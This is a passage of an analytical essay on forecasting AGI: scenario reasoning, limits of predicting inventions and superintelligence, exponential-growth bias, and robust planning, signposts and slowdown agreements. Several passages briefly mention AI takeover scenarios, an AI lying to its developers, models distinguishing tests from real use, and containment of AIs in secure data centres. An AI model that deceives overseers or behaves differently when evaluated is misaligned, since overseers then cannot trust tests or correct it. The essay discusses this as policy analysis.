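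Professional forecasters did something similar. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 of them at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (Both are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

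Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by how well a description fits what they know and how easily they can imagine it. Linda sounds like a feminist, and a break in relations is easier to imagine when an invasion gives a reason for it. Similarly, a reader who doubts that AI will take over the world may find it more plausible after reading about a stolen model, a frightened president and a 6–4 vote.

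Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it would be about 35%. A reader who finds each step likely can easily end up believing the whole story, even though it is probably false by her own estimates.

This argument applies much more to the story than to its outcome. An AI takeover does not require China to steal a model in February 2027. If only four of the ten steps are necessary, the outcome has a 41% chance, and other routes to it could raise that further. Mowshowitz complains that people often find one doubtful step in a story of disaster and conclude that everything will be fine.

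Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should have been higher than 50%. Likewise, if AI takes over most AI research, the later steps of *AI 2027* become more likely than they seem today.

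### When a scenario is useful anyway

Scenario writers reply that a story can be valuable even if it won't come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that the American military simulates a war over Taiwan for the same reason. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

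The Government Office for Science can rely fully on this reply because it offers its scenarios only as tests, but Kokotajlo and colleagues can rely on it only partly because they also say their goal is "predictive accuracy". But they can fairly ask readers to judge each prediction separately. Someone who makes ten separate predictions at 80% each should expect eight to come true, though probably not all ten. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many things wrong, but it anticipated American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT.

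The reply is strongest when the lesson doesn't depend on the scenario's details. A company that reads about the theft in *AI 2027* and finds that its own models are just as easy to steal has learned something useful, even if the thief turns out to be someone else. The reply is weaker when a plan needs events to unfold as written. The slowdown ending depends on the discovery of the AI's lies, a close vote, and researchers finding a way to make a superintelligence safe within months. A government that counted on all three would make the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

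Scenarios also can't always settle how much to spend. If $1 billion of security would prevent a theft that does $50 billion of damage, it is worth buying as long as the chance of the theft is above 2%, and officials may be confident of that without a precise forecast. If the security cost $15 billion, they would need to know whether the chance was above 30%, and they couldn't learn that by adding detail to the scenario.

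## Why the effects resist concrete description

*AI 2027* never describes the advice its superintelligence gives. Several philosophers and AI theorists have argued that nobody can fill in this part of the story, because it depends on discoveries and decisions that no living person can work out. Psychologists have looked for other obstacles in how people extend trends and imagine distant events. Better methods may correct forecasters' biases, but forecasters still won't be able to describe inventions that nobody has made.

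### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, wanted to refute theories such as Marxism that claimed to know where history was heading. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of human history.

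It is hard to deny that knowledge influences history, and AGI would strengthen that influence, since its main product might be new knowledge. The second premise, that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow, needs more support. Popper argued that a scientist who could work out today what she will discover next year would have discovered it today. He thought the same was true of a calculating machine.

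This applies to the content of a discovery but not to everything about it. In 2000, mathematicians knew that either smooth flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth or some can break down. They could have worked out what each answer would mean for physics, though none could have written the proof. Similarly, nobody can describe the drug that will cure dementia, but it is easy to predict that it would leave many care-home beds empty.

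The conclusion is also too broad if it covers all of history, because new knowledge affects some things much more than others. Everyone who will turn 20 in 2045 has already been born, so a demographer can estimate their number fairly well. Popper accepted such exceptions. He said he had refuted predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the outcome, and he left room for economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, too, described tendencies rather than inevitable events, in which case Popper's argument does not apply to him. Nor does it apply to most economic models of AI, because they predict only what would happen if machines could do certain tasks. It does count against an unconditional, detailed history of the 2040s in which AI makes major discoveries every week.

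Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, developed Popper's idea in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about two people in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. By the time the first has described the rim, the spokes and the axle, nobody else can invent the wheel, because he has just done it. The argument has four steps:

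1. To predict a particular invention, a forecaster has to say what it is.
2. If the invention is a new concept, anyone who can say what it is already has the concept.
3. Having the concept is the main part of inventing it.
4. Therefore nobody can predict such an invention before somebody invents it.

The third step works for the wheel, but people often conceive of a machine long before anyone builds it. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke described satellites that would stay above one point on the equator and relay broadcasts. The first such satellite went up in 1964. People also described AGI in some detail before anyone knew how to build it, as Gubrud did in 1997.

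MacIntyre's argument therefore applies only to effects that depend on concepts nobody has. Amodei's forecast for biology includes some effects that do and some that don't. He can list the diseases that AI might cure, because they already have names. But many of the cures depend on research tools that don't exist yet, and he can't say what the next ten tools will be. No one can estimate how much of AI's effect will depend on new concepts, which seems the best reason to leave part of any scenario blank.

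MacIntyre accepted that parts of social life are predictable, since people keep to timetables and many statistical patterns are stable. He disputed the claim of managers and social scientists to have a predictive expertise that others lack. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces this long-running critique of the human sciences to an anti-elitist humanism that MacIntyre took from the British New Left.

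### Predicting a smarter agent

Early in his career, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about a person with greatly enhanced intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital, a reference site for which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, uses the name "Vinge's Law" for the rule that a character can't be smarter than the author.

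Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. You can't play that well, so you can't always predict its moves.

The logic is sound, but a good player can still predict many of the machine's moves, since some are forced and others are obvious. If she can guess 60% of them, her chance of guessing all 40 in a game is about one in 750 million, and she will tend to miss the ones that make the machine better than she is. Similarly, most of a superintelligence's steps may be ordinary, but a human writing a story about it wouldn't think of the decisive ones.

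Yudkowsky argues that people can still know some things about minds smarter than their own. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program gets smarter, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result.

This works only if the program is much better than its opponent. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by 4–2 and won the second by only 3½–2½, so it would have been unwise to predict either result confidently. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess without studying human games, is a much safer bet. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical contest between AlphaZero and all the world's grandmasters, who work together on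 one move a day. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one.

A forecaster also has to know what the program is trying to achieve. Everybody knew that Deep Blue was trying to win at chess, but developers do not yet have a reliable way to set or check the goals of a very capable AI. The prediction that such an AI will achieve its goals is therefore consistent with both endings of *AI 2027*, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone and one in which it obeys a small committee.

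The rules of chess also limit what the program can do. As Arbital points out, a beginner can't foresee how a chess program will beat him, but he knows it won't knock over the board. An AI with money, internet access and control of robots isn't limited to a short list of allowed actions.

A system doesn't have to be highly intelligent to be unpredictable. According to Arbital, a system that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching for solutions where they wouldn't look.

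AlphaZero is far stronger than any human chess player, yet its moves mostly agreed with human theory, which is some evidence that superhuman play need not look completely alien. But people had studied chess for centuries, and its rules do not change. In a field where people know only some of the rules, they might not even recognise a solution. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. She wouldn't understand the design because she wouldn't know that a gas cools when it expands, though she would understand the sentence "this box keeps a room cool in summer".

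### What electricity needed before it paid

The main effects of an invention can also remain unclear even when everyone is familiar with it, because they depend on other inventions. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", about the electrification of American factories.

| Date | State of electrification |
| --- | --- |
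| 1879 | Practical light bulbs exist; the first power stations follow about two years later |
| About 1900 | 3% of homes have electric light; electric motors provide less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive |
| About 1920 | Motors provide about half of it |
| 1919–1929 | Manufacturing productivity grows by more than 5% a year, after about three decades below 1% |
| 1930 | Electricity provides about 80% of factory power |

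The figures for 1900 come from *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*, a posthumous tribute to David, and the figure for 1930 from *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). Compounded over thirty years, growth below 1% a year raises output per unit of input by less than 35%, while growth above 5% a year raises it by at least 63% in ten years.

History News Network explains why the gains took so long. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and all the belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor still had the old building and shafts. The bigger change came when each machine got its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

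Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that electricity reduced the energy factories needed to run their machines, but that the increase in output from the same capital and labour was more important. An engineer in 1900 could have correctly forecast the energy savings, but to forecast the increase in output, she would have had to design a kind of factory that hardly anyone had built.

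It is less certain how much of the 1920s boom was due to electricity. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups between the 1910s and the 1920s, which suggests a common cause, but factories were also adopting assembly lines and other new methods. *Gains from factory electrification* notes that the original census records no longer exist, so economists have had little data on individual factories. It fills part of this gap with state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

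When economists in 1990 were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity, David replied in his article that people in 1990 were about as far from the invention of the microprocessor as people in 1900 had been from that of the light bulb. This implied that the gains were still to come, and American productivity growth did rise in the second half of the 1990s. David didn't have to predict web search or online shops to make this forecast, but one success is little evidence that new technologies keep to a forty-year timetable.

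AI could take effect faster than electric motors did, since a company can install software without putting up a new building. Unlike a motor, an AGI could presumably also invent the changes needed to put it to use, such as a new way to run a hospital and the software for it. That would shorten the delay and make the result harder to foresee.

### When people hear the forecast

*Idea Technology and Ideology* argues that a false theory about people can become true if enough people believe it, whereas predicting a planet's path doesn't change it. A firm that stops hiring graduates because it expects AGI helps produce the weak job market it expected. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. If Hinton's 2016 warning had persuaded most medical students to avoid radiology, the resulting shortage would have made radiologists even more valuable.

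A public forecast can be right even if people react to it. Suppose AI would eliminate 10 million jobs if nobody saw it coming, and that governments save one job for every two that forecasters say will disappear. If forecasters predict 10 million losses, governments save 5 million jobs and only 5 million disappear. But if they predict 6.7 million, governments save about 3.3 million and the forecast comes true. In 1954 Herbert Simon and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani independently showed that a forecast of this kind can exist as long as people's reactions change smoothly with what they hear.

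Political reactions to a forecast may be abrupt. Suppose a government bans the technology only if the forecast exceeds 6 million job losses. A forecast of 7 million then leads to a ban and no losses, while after a forecast of 5 million there is no ban and 10 million jobs are lost. No published number comes true, but the forecaster could still make an accurate conditional prediction, such as "10 million jobs will go unless the government bans it".

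### Underestimating exponential growth

In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the series reaches 22,026 after five more steps. Most people guess a far lower number.

In classic experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

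Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate a formula that fitted the answers well. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it as if the factor were

αe^(βb)

where α varies from person to person and β was typically about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. In the series above, b is 1. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72, and would expect 403 instead of 22,026.

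Timmers and Wagenaar then gave students in Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, with 30 seconds for each problem. The errors were much smaller, and the best quarter of the students got about the right answer. People can often describe growth as a decline, for example by giving the amount of petrol a dollar buys instead of its price. Someone explaining AI progress could likewise show the falling cost of a fixed task.

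*Intuition and exponential growth*, a 2021 study, found the same bias in forecasts of an epidemic. The true values in the table are the number of cases there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. Between 111 and 116 people answered each version.

| Description of growth | True value | Median answer | Share of people biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
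| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Describing growth in doubling times helped a lot, though most people still made mistakes when growth was fast. METR is therefore sensible to describe AI progress this way.

The bias also appears outside artificial tasks. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high at first and too low at the end, and understated the growth by 45.7%. People are much better at extending linear trends. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they did this precisely and with little bias.

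A time horizon that has doubled every four months to reach 3.1 hours grew by about 2.7 hours in the past year. Someone who assumes it will keep growing by 2.7 hours a year will expect just under 17 hours after five years. If the doubling continues, it will instead be more than 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Someone who expects 17 hours will picture a better assistant, but it is hard to picture anything for a horizon of 50 working years.

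In the laboratory, however, the experimenter knows that the growth continues, whereas nobody knows whether it will in AI. Most real exponential trends eventually level off, so a person who expects every steep curve to flatten may be using good judgement. Professional forecasters can also calculate growth, although *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and argues that a calculator can't fix a misunderstanding of how growth works. The low forecasts that Todd scored are consistent with the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, though he explained his own errors differently. Even a perfect extrapolation gives only a number, such as a 100,000-hour horizon, and somebody still has to work out what that would mean for a school or a court.

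### Whether distance makes people think abstractly

The construal-level theory of the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman seems to explain why forecasts are vague. It holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than about near ones. A year before a wedding, people think about love and celebration, and by the day before they are thinking about what to wear.

In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The next-year group chose abstract descriptions more often, by 0.92 standard deviations, so a random member of that group would give more abstract answers than a random member of the tomorrow group about 74%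 of the time.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment as part of a project involving 78 laboratories. With 2,941 participants, the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16). The 74% falls to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The project also tested distance in space, which had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original study, and unlikely events, which had an effect of 0.03. For people unlike the participant, the effect was the reverse of the one predicted until the researchers adjusted for the abstract answers also sounding more positive.

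Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, that some translations changed the meaning, and that some of the distances were confusing or weak. Their reanalysis of part of the data and their new study both showed an effect of time. An earlier large experiment, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, had also found one, of 0.28 standard deviations. However, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 SIPS conference talk, reported that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies from the wider literature failed to replicate when researchers repeated them with much larger samples.

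These results suggest that distance in time has a small effect, perhaps between a tenth and a third of the original estimate. An effect of that size can't explain much of the vagueness in forecasts for 2040. The experiments also used familiar activities. A person who says "securing the house" could easily describe the key if asked, whereas *AI 2027* couldn't have included the missing advice, however concretely it was written.

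None of these experiments involved imagining advanced AI. A direct test would be to have forecasters describe daily life one year after AGI arrives, with half told to assume it arrives in 2028 and half in 2045. If both groups wrote in similar detail, that would suggest the difficulty comes from AGI itself. If the 2045 group wrote more vaguely, researchers would still have to check whether those forecasters were thinking more abstractly or allowing for 17 more years of unknown events.

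### What people can forecast without the details

People often correctly predict what an invention will do but misjudge its form or importance. In June 1878, a few months after patenting the phonograph, Thomas Edison published a list of ten uses for it in the *North American Review*. He put dictation first, talking books for the blind second, and music fourth. He also listed toys, talking clocks, recordings of family members' voices, lessons that pupils could replay, and permanent records of telephone calls.

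Almost everything on the list now exists, but Edison got the order wrong. The businesses that rented phonographs to offices in the late 1880s struggled, while machines that played a song for a coin were popular. He also mostly described things people already did, such as writing letters and teaching classes, rather than activities that recording made possible, such as building a song from dozens of separate takes.

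A similar list of uses for AGI would probably be fairly accurate if it included medical advice, tutoring, legal work, programming and drug design. It would be less reliable about which of these mattered most, and it would miss some of the biggest uses.

Forecasters can also reason from incentives. If a company can get the same work done for a tenth of the price, it will try to do so unless the law, its customers or its staff prevent it. This prediction requires no knowledge of how the AI works, but it gives only a direction, and other forces can be stronger. For example, software for reading scans made part of a radiologist's job cheaper, yet radiologists' pay rose.

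Physical limits apply to every intelligence. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. In pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. AI Impacts calculates that an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the bumpers after 12 bounces. Even if an AI could measure the ball's position a thousand times more precisely, it could predict only about four more bounces. Chaos also limits weather forecasts. Detailed simulations become useless after about ten days, though better methods may add a few more.

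We can therefore reasonably predict that no AI will be able to forecast in January whether it will rain in Paris on the afternoon of 4 July. An AI could still estimate how often it rains there in July. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact path is not. An AI may also be able to control something it can't predict. A pinball player doesn't need to foresee 12 bounces if she can use the flippers after each one, and a superintelligence could likewise correct its plans as it went along.

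### Does the claim rule anything out?

Vagueness can also be a sign that a claim has no content. Booming employment, mass unemployment, longer lives and human extinction would all confirm the prediction that AI will "change everything", so nobody could use it to choose a policy.

A good test of a claim is to ask what it rules out. Popper judged scientific theories in a similar way, by whether any possible observation would contradict them. He admired Einstein's theory of relativity because astronomers could have refuted it. He thought Marx had also made testable predictions, but that Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence when the predictions failed. Forecasters should therefore state what would count against a claim before they know the result, and then stick to it.

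A vague claim can pass this test. A meteorologist who won't say whether it will rain on 4 July can still say that July will be warmer than January, and can explain which details she leaves out and why she can't know them. Likewise, someone who says that a superhuman chess program will win by unforeseeable moves has ruled out nearly every game in which it loses to a beginner. The claim "AI will cut deaths from cancer by at least half within ten years of AGI" doesn't specify the drugs involved, but it would be false if the death rate barely changed.

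The claim that a superintelligence could do things we can't imagine rules out almost nothing by itself. It is a good reason to put less trust in any detailed story, including a reassuring one. It becomes an evasion when someone uses it to defend a particular story, for example by answering every objection to an AI takeover scenario with "the AI would find a way." The same answer could defend a story in which the AI cures every disease and hands power back.

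A single probability doesn't rule anything out either, since an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, but a set of probabilities can make some results very unlikely. If a forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 90% each, the chance that five or more fail should be only about 1 in 600. A claim can also be informative if it makes an observation more likely than rival claims do. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that employment of young programmers will fall next year and another gives 40%. A fall would double the odds of the first theory relative to the second. If both theories give 60%, the result can't help anyone choose between them, even if their predictions about the distant future are very different.

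A claim can rule out many outcomes and still be wrong, like Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A claim about 2060 doesn't help much with a decision in 2027 unless it also rules out some earlier outcomes.

Sceptics have to meet the same standard. The claim that AI is a normal technology would be empty if its supporters could call any speed of change normal. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided this with their prediction about AI's skill at forecasting, which anyone can now check against the scores.

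## Planning when neither the date nor the effects are known

Published forecasts for AGI and the milestones close to it range from 2027 to the late 2050s, and nobody can describe the effects in much detail. Governments, firms and households still have to decide what to regulate, build and save for. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a way to make such decisions without first settling on a forecast.

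People face deep uncertainty when they do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each one would be. All three conditions apply to AGI. Researchers dispute whether automated AI research can speed itself up, forecasters' dates are decades apart, and people disagree about how much risk of extinction they would accept for faster cures.

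### Plans that fail least badly

Planners usually look for the plan that works best if their best estimate is right, but that plan may do very badly if the estimate is wrong. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Some of the commentators were good forecasters, but nobody in 1893 could have known which.

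Lempert and colleagues use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines one guess about how the world works with one plan. An analyst picks a promising plan, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. The analyst then changes the plan and searches again. The aim is a robust plan, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, by the standards of any interested party.

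They tried this on environmental policy for the twenty-first century. No fixed policy worked well in every future. The most robust plan set environmental targets for the next ten years, adjusted policy every year to meet them, and eased off if the cost rose too high. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, call this cost limit a "safety valve". The plan did well by four different standards of what makes a future desirable. A group of RAND colleagues then invented surprises to test it further. It still failed in a few futures, and Lempert and colleagues describe the bet a government would make by ignoring them.

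*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using these methods for AI. They are limited because somebody has to program the scenarios, and no program can include an invention that nobody has thought of. Lempert and colleagues recommend including futures that look implausible, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an unlikely one. Planners can also prepare for a future without knowing it in detail. For example, a hospital with spare beds can cope better with an epidemic even if nobody has identified the virus.

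### An example with three plans

Suppose a government can prepare fully for AGI now, wait, or prepare in stages. Full preparation might mean building secure data centres, hiring thousands of inspectors and creating a new income support system, all at once. Under the staged plan, the government trains a small staff, tries out the systems in one region and expands them if warning signs appear. The table gives invented losses for each plan, with the regret in brackets.

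| Plan | AGI early | AGI in the middle | AGI late or never | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full preparation now | 20 (0) | 30 (15) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Waiting | 100 (80) | 20 (5) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Staged preparation | 45 (25) | 15 (0) | 10 (10) | 25 |

The loss from full preparation rises with time because unused equipment and skills go out of date. A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the plans would have had in the same future. If AGI comes early, for example, full preparation loses 20 and waiting loses 100, so waiting has a regret of 80.

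Staged preparation is the best plan only in the middle case, but its largest regret is 25, the smallest of the three plans. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest when people are vague about probabilities.

The rule's main faults also come from ignoring probabilities. Lempert and colleagues warn that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. If someone adds a fourth case in which full preparation works best and staged preparation loses 100 more, the rule favours full preparation, even if the new case has a one-in-a-million chance. The rule also gives one person's view as much weight as a thousand people's, and participants can manipulate the outcome by lying about their beliefs.

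A planner can check the result by trying a range of probabilities. Let p be the chance that AGI comes early, and suppose that the other two cases are equally likely. The expected losses are

full preparation: 35 − 15p

waiting: 10 + 90p

staged preparation: 12.5 + 32.5p

Staged preparation has the lowest expected loss when p, the chance of early AGI, is between about 4% and 47%. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 40% can therefore choose the same plan.

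That agreement depends on the figure of 45, which assumes that a government can still do a lot once the warning signs appear. If late preparation mostly fails and the early loss is 90, staged preparation has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 20% and 24%. Its largest regret becomes 70, so the choice under Savage's rule also changes to full preparation. If the early loss is above 92, staged preparation never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the value of p. Two officials with the same timelines could therefore want opposite policies because only one of them thinks a crash programme would work. Many apparent disputes about dates are probably partly disputes about whether late preparation would work.

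The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that disagreement among experts is no excuse for doing nothing. If 30% of experts said your aeroplane would explode, you would take the danger seriously. This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show how much to prepare, since you lose little by skipping a flight. With a 30% chance of early AGI and the original losses, the expected loss is 37 for waiting, 30.5 for full preparation and about 22 for staged preparation.

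### Signposts and the evidence dilemma

Staged preparation needs signposts, which are observable events that planners choose in advance to trigger a change of plan. For example, a company might launch a product in a test market and expand only if it sells there. With AGI, the hard part is getting the warning early enough. Suppose that under staged preparation, the loss from early AGI is 45 if the warning comes in time and 90 if it doesn't. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, staged preparation beats full preparation when the warning comes in time in at least 39% of early cases. If the chance is 40%, the warning must come in time in at least 81% of them.

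The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In February, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

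Acting in stages makes the dilemma easier to handle if the early steps are reversible and the later ones are quick, but it does little good if the evidence arrives at the same time as the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A signpost that relies on such tests might never trigger.

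Planners also have to agree on who decides whether a signpost has been reached and what happens next. Anthropic set a threshold for the speed of AI progress in advance, but when the company said it had not reached the threshold, METR doubted the claim. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible so that they can postpone a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. They compare this with an environmental assessment for a construction project, which gets the most support if everyone believes that the result will decide whether construction goes ahead. Decision-makers can easily use a promise to "follow the evidence" to avoid a choice in the same way, unless they specify which evidence they mean and how they will respond to it.

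Three American states have passed laws that require companies to provide some of the necessary information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

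If automated research made progress ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a 15-day reporting deadline would leave time for about five months of progress at today's rate, and a 72-hour deadline for about one month. Incident reports also arrive only after something has gone wrong. The Illinois audits could find problems sooner, but they do not start until 2028, and Lifland and his co-authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A state that receives an alarming report or audit must still decide how to respond.

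### Slowing the frontier

The AI Futures Project thinks late preparation would probably fail, so it wants governments to create more time to prepare. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it describes what the writers think should happen instead of what they expect. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

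Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that distrust each other could make the agreement work. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the governments would jointly control the supply of new ones. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. The chips would go into licensed data centres that both sides could inspect, and the two countries would together raise a shared limit on AI's capabilities.

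In the mid-2030s they would pause development, with AIs at about the level of the best human experts. Guards, low-bandwidth connections and other AI systems would keep the AIs inside secure data centres. There the AIs would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The pause could last until the problem was solved.

The project does not aim for the slowest possible pace, because agreements break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a country hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, it might need a little over a decade to build a dangerous AI in secret. Cheaper chips and better methods would also make cheating easier every year.

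If an agreement between the United States and China failed, it could leave the world worse off, since both countries would resume the race with far more computing power than before. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes building new data centres where the rival country can disable or destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart from roughly where it stopped. The plan would require each country to accept that the other could destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its equipment.

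Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions. If the plan cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, a 10% chance of adopting it would lower the overall risk by 3.5 percentage points. That reduction would justify a lot of effort, although any one campaigner could contribute only a small part of the 10%.

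Axios' *First look* (2026) lists obstacles including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo told Axios it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause as a faster first step, with an international agreement to follow. They argued that companies were not on track to align an automated researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

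If AGI is far off, a ban on intelligence explosions does little harm, because it forbids something that would not have happened. Inspections would still cost money, and companies would have to publish their research methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement that would prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. It acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. If the danger turned out to be remote, most of these harms would bring no benefit.

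### Building the means to slow down

A government can fund ways to slow AI research before deciding whether to use them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. They argue that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

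Building the tools is a much smaller step than the pause, or at least slowdown, that more than half of the AI researchers in a November survey wanted. It is closer to buying an option, which means paying now for the right to do something later. If the tools cost $5 billion and a successful slowdown would prevent $1 trillion of damage, they are worth building if there is more than a 0.5% chance that somebody will need them, use them and find that they work. The $5 billion figure is fairly realistic. Kokotajlo says the initial hardware for verifying an agreement would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

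Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to build. If automated AI research arrives in 2027, a government that waits for a clear sign before starting work will probably finish too late. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has less reason to hurry, but would lose little by starting now.

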